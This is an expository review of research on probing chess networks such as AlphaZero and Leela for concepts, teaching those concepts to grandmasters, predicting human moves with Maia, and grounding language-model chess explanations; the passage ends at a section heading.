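*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, looked for human concepts with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a concept from the network's activity. One example is the bishop pair, which a player has while both their light-squared and their dark-squared bishop are still on the board. A probe for it works like this:

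1. A program labels many positions, with 1 if the player to move has the bishop pair and 0 otherwise.
2. The researchers run the positions through the network and record the activity at one layer, which is a long list of numbers.
3. They fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum predicts the label as well as possible. A penalty keeps most of the weights at zero.
4. They test the formula on positions that they did not use for fitting.

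If the predictions are good, the layer contains information about the bishop pair that a weighted sum can extract. But a probe might also succeed because the concept is obvious from the board, or because even an untrained network happens to transform the board input in a useful way. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the raw board and to a network with random weights. For many concepts these probes did poorly, so the trained network must have computed something relevant.

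The researchers tested for the components of an older Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety, and for 116 concepts they programmed themselves. In many cases accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. It also rose from layer to layer through roughly the first half of the network before levelling off. The later layers might be selecting the move or computing something the researchers didn't test for. Another method found patterns in those layers, most of which remain unexplained.

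McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes measure only correlation, but they found signs that some of the concepts matter to AlphaZero's play. When they predicted the network's evaluation from the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled close to the conventional piece values. Material became a good predictor early in training, followed by king safety and mobility. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, saw the same order when he compared games between versions from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. He found that the program handled material well by 32,000 steps and that its main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety.

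### From a line of play to a direction

A probe needs labels, so it can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut and colleagues replaced the labels with AlphaZero's search. In any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it rejected. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present in the positions along the chosen line than in those along the rejected lines.

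They represent a concept as a list of weights $v$, one for each number in the layer's activity $z$. This list is also called a direction. The weighted sum $v^{\top} z$ measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find a concept, they solve

$$\min_{v} \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z^{+}_{t} \;\ge\; v^{\top} z^{-}_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

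$z^{+}_{t}$ is the activity after $t$ half-moves of the chosen line, and $z^{-}_{t,j}$ is the activity at the same depth in a rejected line that starts at step $j$. $T$ is the depth of the lines. $\tilde{T}$ is the latest step at which a rejected line may start, normally five less than $T$ so that the lines have enough moves to develop. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimising it sets most of them to zero.

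Suppose a layer had only three numbers. After one half-move, its activity is (3, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (3, 2, 1) on a rejected one. After two, it is (1, 6, 4) and (1, 3, 9). The weights (0, 1, 0) separate the lines, since 5 is more than 2 and 6 is more than 3. The third number would not do, because it is equal at the first step and lower on the chosen line at the second. (Read literally, the inequalities also hold if every weight is zero, so a working version has to require the chosen line to score higher by some margin.)

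Some good plans prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality, so that the concept is weaker on the chosen line. They skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

A direction that satisfies these conditions is easy to find, because one of the layers Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 numbers, while a line of ten half-moves gives at most 50 inequalities. The direction can therefore separate the lines from one position and mean nothing anywhere else. They expected many of their candidates to be like this, or to be concepts that people already know, so most of the work is filtering them.

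They also narrowed the search beforehand. They looked at the last layer of the main part of the network and at a layer that feeds the policy, because AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity there than human games did. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which gives the stronger one an expected score of about 61% against the other. If an idea separates the two versions, AlphaZero probably learned it late in training, after the basics.

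### The two filters

A concept is useful for teaching only if it applies to more than one position. For each direction, Schut and colleagues collected other positions, which they call prototypes, where it also separated the chosen line from a rejected one.

They then tested whether a weaker program could learn from the prototypes. The student was a version of AlphaZero's network from partway through training. They picked the latest version whose top move matched the final network's in less than 20% of the concept's prototypes, so it could play chess but apparently had not learned the concept. They trained it to imitate the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two networks' top moves matched on the rest.

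Any lesson from a stronger network might help, so as a control, the researchers trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copies that studied prototypes improved more on new prototypes of the same concept. After 50 passes through a small set, the prototype-trained copies reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

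The copies that studied prototypes also improved more on random positions, which is harder to interpret because a specific idea should mainly help where it applies. The prototypes may be more instructive than average positions, perhaps because Schut and colleagues had selected them from cases where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. If so, the filter partly measures the general quality of the lesson rather than the teachability of one concept.

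This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The other filter compares each remaining concept with human games. From a large sample of grandmaster games, the researchers worked out the main directions in which the network's activity varies, $u^{h}_{1}, u^{h}_{2}, \ldots$, and did the same with AlphaZero's games to get $u^{a}_{1}, u^{a}_{2}, \ldots$ They then tried to rebuild the concept from the first $k$ directions of each set. Its novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

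$$\min_{\beta}\Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u^{h}_i\Bigr\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u^{a}_i\Bigr\rVert^2$$

For example, if the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.25, the score is 0.05. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested. This requirement removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the student test, so out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the student test and 175 would pass both.

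Passing the novelty filter is weak evidence that people don't know a concept. The filter compares the concept with games grandmasters have played, and they may understand ideas that rarely appear on the board. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions would probably describe them a little better even if the ideas were familiar. But more than a quarter of the remaining concepts failed the filter, so this bias can't have been overwhelming.

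### The lesson and the test

Four grandmasters took part. All of them had held world championship titles, and they ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Schut and colleagues chose players of this level because they thought that only people at the frontier of human chess could absorb ideas from beyond it. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set, which made 13 concepts in total. The study had three phases:

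1. The grandmaster chose a move in four positions for each concept, without help.
2. The grandmaster saw the same positions again, along with the lines that AlphaZero's search considered best.
3. The grandmaster chose a move in new positions for the same concepts, again without help.

The researchers randomly split each concept's positions between the first and third phases. They never told the players what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. The players had a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts because their availability was limited. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

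| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report a 6% gain for the fourth grandmaster, but they seem to have overlooked that the second test had one fewer position.

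After the lesson, the players faced new positions without help, so the study measured retained skill, though only over a short time. Even players of this strength chose AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the positions before the lesson, and they still missed it more than half the time afterwards.

### A bishop move with a hidden point

In one position from the first phase, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

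White loses no time by moving the bishop twice, because Black has also spent a move on the pawn. Once Black castles, the position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

The pawn on h6 matters a few moves later. After exchanges in the centre, White's queen is on d4. Black moves a knight to g4, uncovering a black bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores this and takes the knight, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points for six on the usual scale. White then continues developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn were on h7.

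In another, quite different position for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2, and in one line it prepares to sacrifice a pawn on b4, close to White's own king on b1. Players usually avoid such a sacrifice because it exposes the king. After studying AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster saw the point of the queen move but called the pawn advance "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four positions before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards.

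Roughly, in both positions a modest move improves a piece and prepares an unusual sacrifice several moves later. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common for AlphaZero. Provoking a pawn weakness and sacrificing for a long-term advantage are both familiar ideas, but the grandmaster was surprised to see them combined in positions where a player would normally make a routine move.

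### Could the grandmasters have improved for other reasons?

Four people is a very small sample, and one of them accounts for five of the 11 additional positions solved. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and describe the gain as statistically significant. The standard error estimates how far an average could be off by chance, and theirs seems too small for their own counts. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 positions, so the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3.

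The average might still be statistically significant with that larger error, but a cruder check is less favourable. If each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed to draw statistical conclusions.

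The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the sample size. When the researchers taught the student network, they compared training on the concept's positions with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison with people. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions from other concepts and then taken the same test. Without such a group, it is hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned the concept or got used to the exercise.

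The researchers' choice of positions makes this worry more serious. They used positions where strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed and where an earlier version usually missed the answer, so the solutions tend to be surprising. The grandmasters got no feedback in the first phase, but in the second they could see that the natural move was often wrong. A player who learned only to distrust the natural move might well score higher in the third phase.

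Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players should be harder to prime than weaker ones because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas when they analyse. This is plausible as a claim about chess habits, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Even a player who always considers unusual moves has to decide which one to submit, and the lesson showed the grandmasters what kind of answer counted as correct.

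The new positions may also have been harder or easier than the old ones. Dividing the positions at random prevents systematic bias, but with about four per concept in each test, the tests could still differ greatly in difficulty by chance. Schut and colleagues mention this, and also that some players may have overthought their answers.

Some of the new positions may also have resembled the old ones closely enough for a player to solve them without understanding the idea. Remembering moves wouldn't have been enough, because the positions were different. But the same direction in the network's activity had selected both sets, and it could respond to a type of opening or pawn structure as well as to an idea. If several positions came from similar openings, a player could copy the bishop's move to g5 without understanding the queen sacrifice. The grandmasters' low scores after the lesson suggest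 that such resemblances were rarely obvious, but the scores can't rule them out.

### Agreement with AlphaZero

The marking depended on AlphaZero's choice, so a player who chose a different but equally good move got no credit. A much stronger engine's choice is usually a sensible standard, but McGrath and colleagues found that it can vary between training runs. They trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks on a well-known opening position where strong players consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two networks gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the other reply nearly as high a probability. These were the probabilities before any search, which might have reduced the difference. Still, whether a grandmaster agrees with AlphaZero might depend on the training run.

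In the bishop example, AlphaZero's move seems to achieve something that the grandmaster's doesn't. Researchers could check this across the whole test by having other strong engines evaluate every answer. If the players' moves also improved on that measure, they would have learned more than how to match AlphaZero's choices.

Researchers could also test whether people have learned a concept separately from which move they choose. Kim and colleagues suggest having the machine teach through examples, conversation and quizzes. Researchers would then show people a new position, ask whether a particular "superhuman chess concept" is present, and compare their answers with the machine's. A player who had only become more adventurous would have no advantage on such a test. The test would be hard to use with the 13 concepts as presented to the grandmasters, though, because the grandmasters never knew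 which positions illustrated the same concept.

### Teaching without words

Schut and colleagues taught by example because coaches already do so with puzzles, and because it avoids relying on a program's written explanation, which could be wrong or misleading. It also avoids having to put AlphaZero's concepts into existing chess vocabulary.

Nobody can say exactly what the grandmasters learned. In their comments on the positions, they described some of the ideas as "something new" and "very complicated". These comments show that the moves surprised them, but not whether any player had grasped the common idea behind four positions or had only appreciated four separate solutions.

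The researchers tried to describe the concept with the bishop and queen moves by measuring how it relates to concepts that people have already labelled. They found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. Both links fit the example positions, but a player told only "space and recapture" would be unlikely to find the bishop move.

Schut and colleagues suggest making the lesson interactive. A grandmaster could try a move against AlphaZero and see how it replies, which would show why a natural alternative fails. In the bishop example, a player could move directly to e3, try the same queen sacrifice and watch it lose. This would probably be a better lesson than a fixed list of good lines. They also think players might gain deeper insights with unlimited time, and that less expert players might need a different kind of teaching.

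The researchers haven't released AlphaZero or the grandmasters' individual answers, but they have published all the positions used in the study, so another team could repeat the human part with more players and a control group.

### Do such concepts carry over?

Later researchers have applied parts of the method to other chess networks, with mixed results. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on a Leela network instead of fitting a new direction for each position. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the first one's activity with a few active features from a large set. One group of features was meant to capture what chosen and rejected lines have in common, and another was meant to capture how they differ.

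The features distinguished the lines only weakly. A simple classifier that used the second group to tell positions on chosen lines from positions on rejected ones had an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) The group meant to be common to both kinds of line did almost as well, at 0.54, and all the features together reached 0.58. A few features that Poupart picked out by hand seemed to represent familiar ideas, such as protecting pieces and threats by a rook.

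This suggests that features which explain AlphaZero-style choices across many positions are hard to find. It doesn't refute Schut and colleagues, who fitted each concept to a single position and then discarded about 98% of the results. Ideas that people can put into words also tend not to generalize across positions. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) found that most of the ideas language models offer to explain a move fail on unseen positions.

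Chess960 provides a harder test because it shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, making memorised openings useless, while ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays standard chess at about 2750 Elo without search but drops to nearer amateur level in Chess960. They had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six human concepts. They adapted Schut and colleagues' method to find a direction for each concept in standard positions, and checked how well the direction identified the concept in both games.

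| Concept | Accuracy in standard chess | Accuracy in Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding. They describe the drop in accuracy from standard chess to Chess960 as 10–20%, but it ranges from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points across their three methods. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so the directions kept most of their advantage over chance in Chess960.

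The decline could also come from the directions rather than the network. A direction fitted to standard positions may partly track things that tend to accompany a knight outpost in standard chess, such as a common pawn structure. Directions that Lomasov and colleagues fitted to Chess960 positions alone reached only 66–76%, which might suggest that the network itself represents the concepts less clearly there. But 40 positions per concept are very few for fitting and testing a direction.

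In their results, accuracy also fell with depth, from up to 85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. That would fit with the unexplained later layers of AlphaZero, and Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts near the end of that network. But the information could also fade without anything new taking its place, because a network that has almost selected a move may no longer need to represent who controls the centre.

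Lomasov and colleagues tested only human concepts, in a different network from AlphaZero's. Nobody appears to have tested the 13 concepts from the grandmaster study in Chess960. Doing so would be useful for testing the players too. If a grandmaster studied a concept in standard positions and then found more of AlphaZero's moves in positions from Chess960's shuffled setups, similar openings could hardly explain the improvement.

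## Engines trained to predict or partner weaker players

Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's lines, but most players would struggle to use them. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young et al., 2024) notes that people who copy an engine's move in their own games often can't follow it up. A good teacher therefore needs a model of the learner to estimate which moves that player will find.

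In an invented example, a player can choose between a sacrifice and a quiet move. The sacrifice wins if the player then finds three difficult moves in a row, but missing any of them lowers the player's expected score to 0.1. The quiet move keeps a small advantage, with an expected score of 0.65. A player who finds each difficult move 60% of the time will find all three about 21.6% of the time, so the sacrifice has an expected score of 0.216 + 0.784 × 0.1 ≈ 0.29. For a player who finds each move 95% of the time, it is about 0.87. A conventional engine would recommend the sacrifice to both players.

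In *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess*, Cohen argues that players should ask which move is best for them, at their own strength, against their actual opponent. Cohen suggests consulting Leela Odds, a version of Leela designed to beat people despite starting with fewer pieces, and playing the move that most lowers the engine's estimate of its own chances.

That might win more games without being the best way to learn. The sacrifice is a bad practical choice for the weaker player, but studying it might help them find such moves later. To choose lessons, a teacher has to know which moves a student can't find yet but could soon learn to find.

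### Predicting human moves and mistakes

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, an engine that predicts human moves. It uses the same kind of network as Leela but learned from human games on Lichess instead of self-play. The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band. Maia plays the network's most probable move without searching, because even a short search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

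They tested every version on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out early moves and moves made with little time on the clock.

| Engine | Rating band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200–1299 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700–1799 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900–1999 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, searching 15 plies | 1900–1999 | 41.1% |

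Chess websites usually create easier opponents by limiting how deeply Stockfish searches. This makes Stockfish weaker, but not more like a weak human. Even the version that searched only one ply ahead predicted the moves of 1900-rated players better than those of 1100-rated players.

Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* reports that when players made a terrible mistake, such as leaving a queen where the opponent could take it for free, Maia predicted the exact move more than 25% of the time. This shows that weaker players don't simply play like stronger ones with more random blunders. The researchers suggest that players should work on their predictable mistakes and worry less about the random ones. This is sensible advice for errors that are common at a player's level, but a player may also have a misconception that few others share, and the resulting mistakes would look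 random because Maia could not predict them.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, which they defined as losing at least 10 percentage points of winning probability. Given the position, the players' ratings and the clock times, it was right 71.7% of the time. Half of the test moves were blunders, far more than in real games, so a larger share of its warnings would be false alarms in practice. For positions that many players had faced, another network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of those players had blundered.

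### One model for all ratings

The nine separate Maia models can make contradictory predictions about how players improve. In one puzzle with a checkmate in one move, Maia 1100 chose the mating move and Maia 1700 did not. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine models with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. In the same puzzle, the probability Maia-2 gave to the mating move rose steadily from 22% at a rating of 1100 to 45% at 1900, and the mate was its first choice from 1500 upwards. Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose with every step in rating in 27% of 100,000 sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original models.

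A smooth curve can still be inaccurate. Most positions from real games occur only once, so nobody can observe how often players of each rating would find the right move. Puzzles that thousands of people have attempted would provide a better check.

*Chessformer* introduced the current version, Maia-3, which also takes the previous seven positions into account. Its developers compared several models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes. One of the models was Allie, an engine from Zhang, Jacob and colleagues' *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). Allie also models how long people think and when they resign.

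| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

The table may understate Maia-2's accuracy, because Tang and colleagues trained it only on slower games. In June 2026, *Matilda* (2026) still described Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves. Two months later, *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reported 55.2% accuracy for a much smaller model, but on a different set of slower games, so the figures aren't comparable. Adding clock information to that model improved its accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, which suggests that some mistakes are due more to time pressure than to missing knowledge. No model could reach 100%, because the same person may play different moves in the same position on different days.

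A model of the average 1500-rated player can also mispredict an individual player at that rating. Adapting the original Maia to one person required at least 5,000 games by that player. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduces this to about 20 by starting from the profiles of other "prototype" players, which makes personal models feasible for ordinary learners.

### Choosing lessons from the predictions

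These models could help a teacher pick positions that are slightly too hard for a student. Let $p_r(x)$ be the predicted probability that a player rated $r$ finds the best move in position $x$. For a student rated 1500, a simple score for each position would be

$$L(x) = p_{1700}(x) - p_{1500}(x)$$

With invented numbers, the score would sort positions like this:

| Position | Found at 1500 | Found at 1700 | Score | Use as a lesson |
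|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaking a captured queen | 96% | 98% | 2 | The student can already do it |
| Fork two moves ahead | 25% | 60% | 35 | Good candidate |
| Long-term queen sacrifice | 1% | 2% | 1 | Too hard for now |

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at some higher setting and every setting above that. A teacher could select the positions where the switch happens between 1500 and 1700. Jiao and colleagues also wrote programs that check a position for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. In 93.6% of the positions, the weaker settings failed to deal with at least one of these concepts and the stronger settings dealt with it correctly. A teacher could therefore group the positions by concept and give the student several examples of each.

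The score indicates which moves a student will probably miss, but not why. One player may overlook a threat while another sees it but miscalculates the reply, and the two need different lessons. Maia-2's internal activity doesn't reveal the reason either. Jiao and colleagues found that linear probes could detect the concepts in it with about 96% accuracy at every rating setting. When they retrained only the network's last layer, the share of best moves at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So Maia-2 can imitate a beginner's mistakes while still carrying the information needed to avoid them, which a real beginner may lack.

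It is also unclear how many positions have a large gap. In the checkmate puzzle, the predicted probability rose by only 23 percentage points over 800 rating points, or about six for every 200. If that is typical, players rated 1700 are mostly just slightly better than players rated 1500 in many kinds of position, and a few well-chosen lessons wouldn't make up the difference.

### Strong engines with weak partners

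Hamade and colleagues wanted engines that play well with a weaker partner. They tested them in two team games, where each team had a strong engine and a copy of Maia 1100 as the weaker partner.

- In the tag-team game, a coin flip before every move decides which partner makes it, and they can't consult each other.
- In "hand and brain", a variant that people also play, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that, as the brain, he often picks inferior moves that suit his partner better.

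The opposing team's strong partner was a version of Leela that plays at roughly 3050 Elo. Hamade and colleagues built three rivals to it:

- *Tree* adds a search to Maia 1100's own network, so it looks ahead along moves that Maia considers likely.
- *Expector* calculates which move gives its team the best chances, given who might play next.
- *Attuned* is Leela's network after further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

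In the tag-team game, Expector chooses the move

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m}\ \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s} w(m, s)$$

where $s$ runs over the four possible results of the next two coin flips, one for the opponents and one for its own team. $w(m,s)$ is the estimated probability of winning if Expector plays $m$ and the players selected by $s$ make the next two moves. A brilliant move scores poorly if Maia would probably ruin it on the next turn.

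The table gives each engine's share of the points against Leela. In the ordinary games, the engines played without partners, and Expector and Attuned were the tag-team versions.

| Engine | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

By the Elo formula, Expector's team performed about 120 points better than Leela's in the tag-team game, although Expector alone was about 315 points weaker than Leela. An engine can therefore give up some strength in exchange for moves that suit its partner. Two copies of Maia lost heavily (last row), so being weak or similar to the partner isn't enough to win.

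Part of this advantage came from setting traps for the Maia on the other team. Hamade and colleagues tested two modified versions of Expector in the tag-team game. The one that only tried to help its partner scored 57.0%, and the one that only tried to trick the opponents scored 62.5%. In hand and brain, Tree led its partner to play slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen alone, and seems to have won by giving the opponents harder problems. A coach with the same objective might focus more on beating the student's opponents than on making the student's next move easier.

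The engines also depended on having the right model of their partner. Tree's score in the tag-team game fell to 41.5% when Maia 1900 replaced Maia 1100. Expector still won with that partner, but it scored only 44.0% with a weakened Stockfish that played at about Maia 1100's level in a different style. It did better with models of 23 individual Lichess players, beating Leela's team by a statistically significant margin with 18 of them while using only the general Maia closest to each player's rating.

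Hamade and colleagues propose calling a strong engine's moves interpretable if a weaker player can follow them up effectively. This standard is practical and requires no written reasons, but it measures how well the weaker player performs with help. The weak partner in their experiments, Maia, couldn't have learned anything because its network didn't change during the games. A human partner might learn from seeing good moves they can follow up, or might learn less because the engine steers the game away from difficult positions. Hamade and colleagues left experiments with people to future work.

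Maia may also represent people less well in these games, because a strong partner can lead it into positions unlike those in its training data. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked this for teams of Maia and Leela and found that Maia still showed several human habits, such as a preference for captures and checks, but not the human reluctance to move pieces backwards.

### Do players improve?

No published study seems to have tested whether people play better after training with Maia or another human-like engine. Maia Chess, the project's website, calls Maia "a powerful tool for improvement", but none of the papers it lists measures improvement.

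The existing experiments with people did not test whether playing these engines improved their chess. Tang and colleagues randomly assigned Lichess players to face Maia or Maia-2, and found that 41.2% asked for a rematch with Maia-2, compared with 40.3% for Maia. Zhang and colleagues had Allie play people online to see whether it could match their strength, and found an average gap of only 49 Elo points. An opponent that people enjoy and have a fair chance of beating may keep them practising.

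The Maia team has released tools that would suit such a test. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia Platform v1* (2025) describes a site where people can solve puzzles, practise positions from their chosen openings against Maia-2, and see how likely players of each rating are to choose a given move. The announcement reports no results on learning.

Playing an engine that makes typical human mistakes may help people improve, because they can practise punishing the errors they will meet in real games. But a human-like opponent will miss many of the player's own mistakes, so a bad habit may go unpunished. Researchers could randomly assign players to spend the same number of hours against Maia, a weakened Stockfish or other people, then compare how much skill they retain. Another group could solve puzzles that Maia selects for their rating, which would also test whether it can choose good lessons.

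## Language models that explain chess moves

Chess engines find strong moves but can't explain them, while language models write fluent explanations of moves they often misjudge. Several research groups have tried to combine the two. They mostly train their systems to pick good moves, then ask another language model or strong players to rate the explanations. One group, at the National University of Singapore, had people solve puzzles with the explanations on screen, but none tested how well people played once the explanations were removed.

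### Invented claims

An explanation can recommend the right move and still contain false statements about the board. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, measured how often this happens. They asked six language models to explain moves to an intermediate player, using 325 position-move pairs. Another language model split each explanation into small claims, such as "the queen on e4 attacks the bishop on b4", and checked them with programs that list attacked squares, play out moves and consult Stockfish.

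Four of the models also wrote explanations with access to such chess tools. For 125 of the pairs, Hebbar and colleagues counted how many of a human expert's points the explanation included.

| Model | False claims, no tools | False claims, with tools | Expert points covered, no tools | Expert points covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
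| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | – | 16.0% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | – | 13.9% | – |

The weakest models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves. The stronger ones lost track of the board several moves into a line. Tools removed most of the simple errors, leaving mainly misjudgements about whether a tactic works. But access to correct facts didn't reliably help a model pick the important ones. (Gemini's coverage fell because it used up its allowance of tool calls and wrote nothing for 25 positions.)

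Newer models have replaced these, so current error rates may be lower. But the checker probably missed some errors. Four club-level players reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 83–94% of its rejections, but only 14–57% of the few claims it accepted.

A judge without such tools does much worse. Jaechang Kim and colleagues proposed a language-model judge for chess commentary in *Bridging the Gap Between Expert and Language Models* (2025), and Hebbar and colleagues tested it on 1,948 explanations. It gave high marks for relevance to 96.9% of the explanations GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, and to the same share of those in which at least half of the claims were false. The judge could distinguish fluent models from clumsy ones, but it couldn't distinguish a model's true explanations from its false ones.

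Kim's team built the judge to go with a commentary system. The system uses probes to detect 21 human concepts in a Leela network, ranks them for the move being explained, and gives the top five to a language model as a guide. The team evaluated the commentary but didn't measure anyone's play. Hebbar and colleagues didn't test whether their explanations were useful to learners either.

### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

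One way to limit what a language model makes up is to give it the engine's line before it writes. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a puzzle and Stockfish's solution, and told it to write as if it were discovering the solution itself. They trained a small model called C1 on about 39,000 of these texts, then rewarded it whenever its first move matched Stockfish's.

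C1 went from solving almost no puzzles to solving 48.1% of a 900-puzzle test. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote C1's training texts, solved 40.8% without seeing the solutions, and GPT-5 solved 76.7%.

The reward depends only on the move, so C1 isn't penalized for giving a false reason if the move is right. The training texts don't describe how Stockfish found the solution either, since their author knew the answer and pretended not to. Reward training raised accuracy overall but lowered it from 26% to 22% on the 100 hardest puzzles. Tang and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning doesn't capture the logic of hard puzzles, though a drop of four puzzles could easily be chance. They tested C1 only on puzzles, not on whether people could learn from it.

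### How QUEEN reads a chess network

A line of moves contains only a small part of what an engine computes. QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues presented in October 2026, gives a language model access to a chess network's internal activity instead. It connects a Leela network to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and almost no chess training.

The Leela network has 15 layers, and each layer produces a list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The language model reads these lists through cross-attention. In simplified form, each connection between the two networks computes

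$$d' = d + \tanh(\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{64} a_s\,W e_s$$

where $d$ is the language model's activity at the current word, and $e_s$ is the chess network's activity for square $s$. The matrix $W$ converts one kind of activity into the other. The weights $a_s$ add up to 1 and depend on the word being written, so the model can draw mostly on the e7 square while writing about a knight on e7. The gate $\tanh(\alpha)$ starts at zero, which means that at first the language model writes exactly as it did before. Training then opens the gate gradually.

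At this stage the model has access to the chess network's activity but can't interpret it. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore trained the connections on questions that a program can answer, in four stages:

1. The current board, for example "List all pieces on the g-file."
2. The moves available on it, for example which pieces can give check.
3. The board after a given sequence of one to eight moves.
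4. The moves available on that later board.

The two networks stayed fixed. The model answered at least 96% of new questions correctly at every stage, and the fourth stage was the hardest. Both the chess network and the questions were essential. After a first round of training on explanations, the full system avoided a serious mistake on the first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles, compared with 9.7% for a version that received the board as text and 1.3% for a version that skipped the questions.

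### Merging explanations of later positions

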